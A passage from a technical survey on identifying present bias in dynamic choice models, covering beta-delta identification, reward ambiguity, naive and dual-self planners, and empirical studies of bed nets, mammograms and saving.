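where M is the difference that the action makes to the expected value of the last period's choice. The researcher can compute M from the choices people make in the last period, so this equation gives him βδ. In period 1, the difference is

D₁ = βδ(A + βδB + δC).

He can compute A, B and C from observed choices and transitions too. C measures how the first choice affects the last period, given how the self in between actually behaves. Since he already knows βδ, he can solve for δ:

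δ = [D₁/(βδ) − A − βδB]/C.

With only two periods, β and δ would appear only as a product, so he could not separate them. With three periods he can, but doing so requires dividing by C. If C is small, a slight sampling error in D₁ produces a large error in his estimate of δ. His estimate of β then moves in the opposite direction, so their product stays the same.

In longer problems, the two equations are polynomials and may have several solutions. Written in terms of βδ and δ, an equation from period t of a T-period problem has degree T − t. By Bézout's theorem, the number of solutions to two such equations is at most the product of their degrees, provided the polynomials have no common factor. Abbring and colleagues' Theorem 2 therefore limits the identified set to at most (T − t)(T − s) pairs of β and δ when the restrictions come from periods t and s. With ten periods and restrictions in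 periods 3 and 5, the limit is 35 pairs. Their Theorem 5 limits the set to at most J² pairs in a stationary problem with J states and no last period.

These limits are often too high to be useful on their own. The margarine model has 120 states, so its limit is 14,400 pairs, although the researcher can narrow the set with other restrictions from the data. Each remaining pair has its own utilities. There may also be no solution, in which case the data reject the model.

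Abbring and colleagues tested the method's precision on simulated data from a three-period problem with six states, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, the method recovered both values. They then drew 100 data sets, apparently with a million simulated people in each. The estimates spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was estimated fairly precisely, but β and δ individually were not. When they fitted an exponential model to data of this kind, they estimated δ at 0.40, so someone with present bias can look like a very impatient exponential discounter.

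They report that the same problem arises in the margarine data, but without the withheld estimates readers can't check how serious it was. (The paper's text dates from May 2020, although this version was posted in July 2025.)

Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to exclusion restrictions not capturing preference reversals well. In Thaler's classic example, someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A researcher who observed such choices directly would have clearer evidence of present bias, provided the person's taste for apples didn't change over the year. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

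A decision that ends the problem can also help recover β and δ. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, study problems that have a last period, utilities that stay the same over time, and one action, such as dropping out of school, that leaves no further choices. Because utilities don't change, if people become more or less likely to take that action as the last period approaches, it must be because less of the future remains. For a sophisticated planner, four consecutive periods of data are enough to recover both parameters, even if the researcher never observes the last period.

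### The timing of a task

These methods assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the random shocks to utility. If he doesn't, he may be unable to learn anything about present bias from when people finish a task.

Suppose a person must do a task today or tomorrow, δ is 1, and half of all people do it today. The cost is random, with a mean of 15, and each person learns the day's cost before deciding. If the cost is equally likely to be 10 or 20, waiting feels like a cost of 15β. People with a β above 2/3 therefore do the task today when it costs 10 and wait when it costs 20. If the cost is 5 or 25, anyone with a β above 1/3 does the task today only when the cost is low. If it is 14 or 16, only people with a β above 0.93 do so. Observing that half of people do the task today is therefore compatible with very different amounts of present bias, depending on how much the cost varies.

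Heidhues and Strack (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*. In their model, the net payoff from finishing the task comes from the same unknown distribution every period, and the researcher knows the exact probability of finishing in each period. Among people who haven't yet finished, this probability rises towards the deadline, whatever their β and δ. Conversely, for any β and δ and any pattern in which the probability never falls, some payoff distribution produces that pattern. This is true for both sophisticated and fully naive planners.

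A rush just before the deadline is therefore not evidence of present bias, although some researchers have treated it as such. A person with consistent preferences may also wait in the hope of a day when the task has a lower cost. The result assumes that delay has no separate cost. In the unpleasant-task example, where each day of delay costs 10, the chance of acting can rise and fall as the deadline approaches.

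Heidhues and Strack also show how much assuming the wrong payoff distribution can distort the estimate of β. They simulated a person with no present bias (β = 1) whose payoffs were uniformly distributed. They estimated β under four other common distributions, using the correct δ and the correct payoff mean and variance. The estimates ranged from 0.561 to 0.819, and some of the wrong models fitted so well that a researcher with limited data would have had trouble rejecting them.

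The researcher can narrow the range of possible β values if he also knows how much a sophisticated person would pay in each period to keep the chance to do the task later. In Heidhues and Strack's example with δ known to be 1, five periods of such data did not meaningfully restrict β, but 20 periods were enough to identify it tightly.

Their result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues', because Wang and colleagues assume that the distribution of the shocks is known. But Abbring and colleagues note that the data they consider can't test that assumption. Much of the precision of an estimate of β may therefore come from the assumed distribution.

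### Utilities that agree only in one setting

Different utilities can produce the same choices even if the researcher knows β, δ and the distribution of the shocks, because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state does not change the choice probabilities.

Skalse and Abate say that two reward functions differ by sophisticated potential shaping if there is a number Φ(s) for each state such that

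Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every action a, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the canonical sophisticated Q-functions for the two reward functions. Their Theorem 6 states that, in a problem of bounded length, choices reveal the rewards up to exactly this kind of difference. For any Φ, one can find a second reward function by working backward from the end of the problem.

The gym example shows what this ambiguity means in practice. The discount function is again 1/(1 + t).

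| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home with a membership | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

The alternative adds 12 to the reward for buying and subtracts 24 from the reward for each option a member has next. At the start, the loss of 24 is one period away, so it counts as 12 and cancels the gain. Once she is a member, both options are worse by 24, so her choice between them stays the same. The two sets of rewards give identical choice probabilities, so no amount of data from this gym can distinguish them.

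The two sets of rewards imply the same effect of a change in the membership fee, but different effects of changes in her discounting or in when the membership starts. If she discounted exponentially with δ = 0.9, buying and exercising would be worth 8.9 under the original rewards and −0.7 under the alternative, so she should join only under the original rewards. Now suppose she keeps her hyperbolic discounting, but the membership starts one period later. She still wouldn't exercise. Buying is worth −1 under the original rewards, so she doesn't buy, but it is worth 11 − 24/3 = 3 under the alternative, so she does.

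Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. Their Theorem 9 covers almost any decision problem of bounded length in which some action affects where the person goes next. If two discount functions give different weights to the next period, then for any rewards there are others that produce the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. A β-δ planner weights the next period by βδ, while an exponential planner with the same δ weights it by δ. Choices made with present bias therefore can't, on their own, show what the person would choose without it. Theorem 8 also covers discount functions that differ only at longer delays, but it guarantees the problem only in some environments.

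Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the researcher knows that leaving a membership unused carries no penalty for the person, he can reject the alternative rewards. Economists often remove the ambiguity by setting the utility of a reference action to zero in every state. Abbring and colleagues do this, and they acknowledge that the data can't reject the choice and that it affects many, though not all, predictions about changed circumstances. Wang and colleagues avoid making this choice in their setting and use simulations to illustrate the bias that a wrong choice causes.

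### A saver who looks exponential

Sometimes we can't even tell from the data whether a person is present-biased. A sophisticated saver with logarithmic utility and no labour income saves the fraction βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) of her resources in the simple stationary equilibrium. An exponential saver with discount factor D saves the fraction D. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, she therefore behaves exactly like an exponential saver with D ≈ 0.93.

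Anyone else for whom the formula gives 0.93 saves the same fraction. If δ is 0.94, β must be about 0.85, and if δ is 0.98, β must be about 0.27. Watching the saver at other interest rates doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the fraction she saves doesn't depend on the interest rate.

The savers still want different things. The exponential saver is content with her saving rate and has no reason to pay for an account that restricts withdrawals. The sophisticated saver wants all her later selves to save more, so she may value such an account. A researcher who assumes exponential discounting will predict the sophisticated saver's saving perfectly when no such account is available, but the prediction may fail once she is offered one.

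### Predictions after a change

Lowering the cost of the exercise habit, like raising its benefit, can have very different effects depending on which equilibrium people play afterwards. Both the low and the high solutions exist at a cost of 0.9, but only the high one remains at 0.8.

The predictions also depend on β and δ. The next table uses the same four pairs as before, each with the cost that fits the original 4%.

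| β | δ | Inferred cost | Share who continue if the cost falls by 0.1 | Share who continue if it falls by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 12% or almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 11% or almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.66 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 10% | 23% |

The researcher could tell the first and last pairs apart only with about 47,000 people. Yet for a cost reduction of 0.2, one pair predicts that nearly everyone will continue, while the other, with δ = 0.5, predicts that fewer than a quarter will. At that δ, the distant benefits of the habit are worth too little for confidence in one's later selves to sustain it. Knowing βδ precisely is therefore enough to describe people who usually quit, but not to predict what happens when a habit can last.

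Sampling error adds to the uncertainty near a jump. With 1,000 people, the estimated cost had a margin of error of about 0.03. If a subsidy lowers the cost by 0.15, the new cost is between 0.82 and 0.88. Since the low solution disappears at about 0.85, the researcher can't tell whether people could remain in it.

A temporary subsidy is even harder to evaluate. Suppose it lowers the cost to 0.8 for a year, so nearly everyone who still has the habit continues. When the cost returns to 1.0, both the low and the high solutions exist again. People may have learned during the subsidy to trust themselves to continue, or they may go back to quitting. The equilibrium conditions allow either outcome, so the researcher needs evidence from earlier temporary subsidies.

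### Mammograms and bed nets

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) uses exclusion restrictions to study whether present bias affects women's decisions to have mammograms. Its model has no last period and allows for partial naivety. Abbring and Daljord later argued, according to a summary by Abbring and colleagues, that the paper's main identification claim has no implications for the model and that its main proof is incorrect and incomplete. The estimates could still be right, and Abbring and colleagues think that their own results may support formal identification of the model. But the original proof gives readers no reason to trust the paper's separate estimates of β and δ.

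Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020) collected data for *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* specifically to solve the identification problem. They studied insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India, where malaria is common. A micro-lender offered the nets on credit to its clients in 47 villages, and the analysis covers 566 households. The nets needed new insecticide after six months and again after twelve.

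Households could choose between two contracts. Under the standard contract, a single net cost 173 rupees, and each re-treatment cost 15 rupees in cash on the day. Under the commitment contract, the household paid 203 rupees on credit for the net and two re-treatments. Of the 287 households that bought nets, 141 chose the standard contract and 146 chose the commitment contract. At the first visit, households re-treated 92% of the nets bought under the commitment contract and 36% of those bought under the standard contract.

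Mahajan and colleagues based their exclusion restriction on people's beliefs about malaria. They asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely they were to catch it with no net, an untreated net or a treated one. A household with more faith in treated nets expects more from buying one, but the exclusion restriction is that this belief doesn't affect the household's current utility. The restriction would fail if people who fear malaria also sleep better under a treated net.

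The researchers also asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. About a quarter reversed their preference at least once when both payments were three months further away. The model treats a reversal as an imperfect sign of time inconsistency and estimates how common each type of planner is without assigning any household to a type.

| Type | Approximate share of households | Estimated β |
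|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | one third | 1, by definition |
| Naive | one half | 0.06 |
| Sophisticated | one sixth | 0.16 |

These values of β are very low. A sophisticated household with a β of 0.16 gives benefits in the next period, about six months away, less than a sixth of the weight of present ones. In the model, however, utility rises in proportion to consumption, so a household short of cash is no more reluctant to spend 15 rupees than any other. If lack of cash explains some of the low re-treatment rate under the standard contract, the estimates may overstate present bias. They also depend on the assumption that all types share the same δ. Without it, the data would give only a range for naive households.

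Mahajan and colleagues find that naive households were more likely to buy the commitment contract than sophisticated ones, which casts doubt on using demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication. A researcher who classified the buyers as sophisticated would have misclassified many of them.

Their model has a fixed last period and random shocks to utility, so each set of parameters gives only one set of choice probabilities. The doubts about their estimates therefore concern the assumptions about beliefs, cash and discounting rather than the choice of equilibrium.

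### A checklist

Before relying on inferred utilities, a researcher can take the following steps.

1. Infer the utilities again for a range of β and δ, and report how far they move. In the habit example, the range should include pairs with the same product, such as 0.5 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0.5.
2. Name the variable that changes the future without changing current utility, and explain why it has no direct effect. Check that the data cover at least three periods.
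3. Plot the likelihood over β and δ together. A long ridge along a constant βδ means that the data have determined only the product.
4. Repeat the estimation with another distribution of shocks that has the same mean and variance.
5. Change the utility of the reference action in some states, adjust the other utilities to keep the fit, and see whether the prediction of interest changes.
6. Search for every equilibrium under the new circumstances as well as the old ones, using several starting points, and report a prediction for each.
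7. Set aside data from people who faced a different cost, benefit or deadline, and test the predictions on them. Another sample from the original situation can't reveal an error that appears only after a change.

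## Using a planner model that has one solution

A researcher can avoid having to choose among equilibria by modelling a planner who plays no game against her later selves, or one whose game has a single solution. Adding enough noise to the planner's choices can also leave a single solution, but the researcher may not believe that people are that erratic. Each alternative rules out some behaviour that the game with multiple solutions allows, and if people do behave that way, the researcher will infer the wrong utilities.

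### A planner who doesn't foresee her lapses

A naive planner solves a new, ordinary maximisation problem at each date. Her Q-function gives each action a value equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best plan that could follow, with all rewards discounted from today. Skalse and Abate prove that this function exists and is unique in every problem of bounded length, and that a policy is naive exactly when it uses only actions that maximise the function.

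Ties therefore cause no jumps in value. In Crossroads, the naive planner values the first step left at 1/2 or R/3, whichever is larger, where R is the delayed reward. As R rises past 2, this value moves smoothly through 2/3, while the sophisticated planner's value jumps from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the exercise habit example (β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9), the naive planner expects her later selves to have no present bias. She continues if the benefit is above about 1.22 and quits if it is below. The sophisticated planner could either continue or quit at any benefit between 1.22 and 2.22. In that range, the naive planner acts like a sophisticated planner who trusts her later selves to continue, and they do.

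In the unpleasant task, she wrongly trusts that she will do the task tomorrow, at a perceived cost of 17.5 instead of 25, so she waits every day until the deadline. She acts at once only if the task costs less than 10. This rule is simple, but it can badly mislead the researcher. A sophisticated person with a cost of 25 and a deadline on day 10 finishes on day 1, and the researcher would conclude that her cost is below 10.

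A naive planner also has no reason to pay for commitment. In the gym example, she expects to exercise, so a contract that forces her to is worth nothing to her, while a sophisticated planner would pay up to 1 for it. A naive person might still accept a commitment contract because its payment terms suit her, as some naive households in the Odisha bed-net study may have done.

These advantages require complete naivety. To model a partially naive planner, the researcher must first solve the game for a sophisticated planner with the bias that the partially naive planner expects to have, so strategic behaviour can return. Laibson and Maxted find that period length still matters even with complete naivety. With β = 0.5 and average annual income of 1, they measured the mean squared gap between annual consumption in their model and in its continuous-time limit. With one-year periods, the gap was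 0.34 for a naive consumer and 0.32 for a sophisticated one. With ten periods a year, both gaps were below 0.005.

Some recent large models assume naivety. *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy* (Maxted, Laibson and Moll, 2025) models naive households that have liquid savings and can borrow against their home equity. Present bias makes these households spend more of any extra money, which strengthens the effect of fiscal policy.

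### When the present lasts only an instant

Harris and Laibson keep the planner sophisticated but make the present last for a random length of time. The planner applies the extra factor β to everything after the present. Harris and Laibson then let the present's average length shrink to zero.

In the limit, what the current self consumes during her instant adds nothing measurable to the total. She therefore values any plan at β times its long-run value v, and all selves rank plans in the same way. Each self still overspends. With wealth x, she chooses consumption c so that

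u′(c) = βv′(x),

whereas a planner without present bias would set u′(c) equal to v′(x).

To prove that the solution is unique, Harris and Laibson construct a substitute consumer who has no present bias but a different utility function, chosen so that both consumers have the same value function, v. The substitute solves an ordinary maximisation problem, which has only one value function because the maximum can't take two different values. The present-biased consumer therefore also has only one value function, and the equation above gives her consumption.

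With logarithmic utility, the substitute's utility while she has wealth is

ln c − [(1/β − 1) − ln(1/β)].

For β = 0.7, the term in brackets is 0.072. The substitute is thus an ordinary consumer with a constant loss of utility that accounts for the harm overspending does to the present-biased consumer.

The proof assumes that the planner has constant relative risk aversion ρ, so she feels the same about risking a given percentage of her consumption whether she is rich or poor. It also requires ρ to exceed 1 − β, or she would spend all her wealth at once. If ρ is below 1, the average return on savings must not be too high. Harris and Laibson consider only stationary strategies, so their theorem doesn't rule out solutions in which the planner stops trusting herself after a lapse.

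The limit is a good approximation if the present is short. With logarithmic utility, no labour income, β = 2/3 and a long-run discount rate of 5%, the consumer spends 7.50% of her wealth per year in the limit. She spends 7.48% if the present lasts a month on average and 7.33% if it lasts a year.

Where income is random, Laibson and Maxted find that ordinary models with periods of about two weeks or less give nearly the same consumption as the limit. Moving from one-year to one-week periods divides what each self spends by about 52 but the typical income shock by only about 7. The next self's wealth then depends mostly on luck, so the current self can't control whether it passes a jump. This result depends on the shocks, since in an economy without them Laibson and Maxted construct a continuum of equilibria with jumps, however short the periods are.

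Shortening the periods doesn't give the exercise-habit model a single solution either. Suppose each period becomes twelve shorter ones, with benefits, costs and discounting scaled to match, and missing one short period still ends the habit. "Always continue" and "always quit" are then both equilibria if the benefit per original period is between about 1.02 and 2.02. This range is lower than before but just as wide. Harris and Laibson's theorem is about how much to consume, and a researcher can't assume it applies to yes-or-no decisions.

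The limit removes the multiple equilibria from Harris and Laibson's saving model, but the saver's behaviour can still change abruptly. If she can't borrow and the average return is below her long-run discount rate, her consumption drops suddenly when her savings run out. With logarithmic utility and β = 0.7, their formula implies that she spends 2.14 times her income just before the drop and her income afterwards.

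### Reading consumption off an ordinary planner

*Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2023) extends this model to random income, costly borrowing and assets that are expensive to sell. The planner's consumption is a fixed multiple of what an exponential planner with the same wealth and income would consume. The multiple is ρ/(ρ − 1 + β) if the planner is sophisticated and β^(−1/ρ) if she is fully naive. A researcher can therefore solve the exponential planner's saving problem with standard software and multiply the resulting consumption by the relevant multiple.

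The next table gives the multiples for β = 0.7. Its last column gives the β at which a fully naive planner would consume the same amount as the sophisticated one.

| Relative risk aversion ρ | Sophisticated | Fully naive | Matching naive β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.73 |

Spending records alone therefore can't show whether someone foresees her own present bias. Maxted suggests looking at procrastination, choices between contracts, and whether people keep to their budgets.

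The result needs two assumptions. The first is constant relative risk aversion, which makes the substitute's utility function a rescaled version of the ordinary one, so the two consumers make the same choices. The second is that the planner never reaches her borrowing limit. At the limit she can't overspend, so the substitute no longer suffers the loss of utility. This would give the substitute a reason to run down her wealth to the limit that an ordinary consumer doesn't have. Maxted defends the second assumption by arguing that people can usually borrow more, for example from a payday lender or a pawnshop, if they pay enough interest. The model allows any finite interest rate, however high.

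Under these assumptions, present bias doesn't affect how much a person puts into illiquid assets. She can always finance extra consumption by drawing on her liquid savings or borrowing, so locking money away doesn't restrain her. A sophisticated saver would therefore not pay for an account that restricts withdrawals. A researcher who observes people paying for such accounts needs a different model, perhaps one in which the borrowing limit does bind.

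More surprisingly, Maxted also proves that if a planner has a steady income and a single asset that pays a low enough return, she takes on some debt when her savings reach zero, however high the interest rate. The debt may be small, but a person who stays at exactly zero for years without borrowing doesn't fit this version of the model. In slides discussing the paper, Choukhmane (2022) concluded that, "under some assumptions", most of his intuitions about present bias were wrong.

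### Paying for self-control

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) replaces the succession of selves with a patient long-run self and a short-run self who cares only about the present. The long-run self can overrule the short-run self, but doing so lowers utility, in a simple version by κ times the immediate reward that the short-run self gives up. Only the long-run self plans ahead, so the researcher can solve the model as an ordinary maximisation problem.

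In the gym example with no discounting and κ = 0.5, exercising takes 16 in effort and another 8 in self-control and brings a benefit of 30, so a member exercises. Buying the membership costs 1 plus 0.5, which leaves a total gain of 4.5, so she joins. If members had no option of going home, she would not need self-control to exercise, and her gain would be 12.5. Removing that option is therefore worth 8 to her, even though she would never have used it. A sophisticated β-δ planner who knew that she would exercise would gain nothing from its removal.

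Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had already proposed a related theory of temptation in 2001, in which a person has preferences over sets of options. Let U be the value of an option as judged beforehand, and W how tempting it is when she chooses. The value of the whole set is then

max(U + κW) − κ max W.

The planner chooses the option with the highest U + κW and loses utility by resisting the most tempting one. Both maxima change continuously with the rewards, so their difference does too.

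Applying the formula to the later choice in Crossroads replaces the jump with a slope. The value of going left at the start is 1/2 for low delayed rewards and rises to 2/3 at a delayed reward of 2. The rise begins at a reward of 1.8 when κ = 1, but at about 1.97 when κ = 10, where it is much steeper.

Levine and Fudenberg count the single solution as an advantage over the β-δ model, along with simpler calculations and what they consider a better fit to evidence about the brain. They concede that multiple equilibria seem to describe some situations well. This matters for the exercise habit because, with one value of κ, two people with the same tastes must behave the same way in their model, except at an exact tie.

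They also disagree with Gul and Pesendorfer about what the theory should include. The basic version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, but they argue for relaxing the axioms to explain why people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy with something else.

In the original dual-self model, the cost of self-control in one period didn't depend on how much self-control the person had just used. If resisting a temptation of size z costs z², then resisting two temptations of size 1 together costs 4, but resisting one just after the other costs only 2 in total. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) considered this implausible and revised the model so that recent self-control affects the current cost.

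Self-control costs can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary dislike. In the exercise habit example, a person with cost parameter κ behaves exactly like a planner without present bias whose effort costs 1 + κ instead of 1. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to observe her when the temptation is absent or find out what she would pay to remove it.

### Learning the planner from data

A researcher who distrusts all these models could try to learn how people plan from their behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated people with various planning biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to imitate their planning, so that they could infer rewards without specifying the bias. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming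 the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural one reduced accuracy by more than learning improved it.

Larger networks might reduce that approximation error, but they can't remove the ambiguity between planner and rewards. As the gym example showed, going home without a membership fits both a sophisticated planner and a resolute one who would enjoy the benefits less. The person would also go home if every reward in that example were reversed and she chose her worst action at each step. A flexible enough planner model can fit all three accounts. To tell them apart, the researcher needs some tasks in which he already knows the rewards, such as experiments with cash payments, and has to assume that people plan the same way in other tasks.

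Work on time inconsistency still uses explicit planners. Skalse and Abate relied on them in 2025, though they called for more psychologically realistic ones.

### Matching the model to the data

Sometimes the data contain direct evidence about how people plan. The researcher can use it to choose a model before he infers any utilities.

| What the researcher observes | Model to try first |
|---|---|
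| People repeatedly predict that they will do better than they do | naive planner |
| Frequent spending records from people with uncertain income who can always borrow at some price | the instantaneous limit, with Maxted's multiple |
| People pay to remove options that they would have resisted anyway | dual-self or temptation model |
| The same people perform many tasks with known rewards | learned planner |
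| People in the same circumstances settle into different habits, or behave differently after a lapse | the game among selves |

In the last case, he should first check whether differences in taste could explain the pattern. If they can't, he would have to invent such differences to explain it with a model that has one solution.

When the evidence doesn't favour one model, an analyst can fit several and compare the utilities they imply. Suppose someone gives up the exercise habit when its benefit is 1.5, and the analyst wants to infer the cost of maintaining it. If she is naive, the cost must be at least 1.23. If she is a dual-self planner with κ = 0.5, it must be at least 0.90. If she is playing the game, it could be as low as 0.675, since she may have quit only because she expected to quit later.
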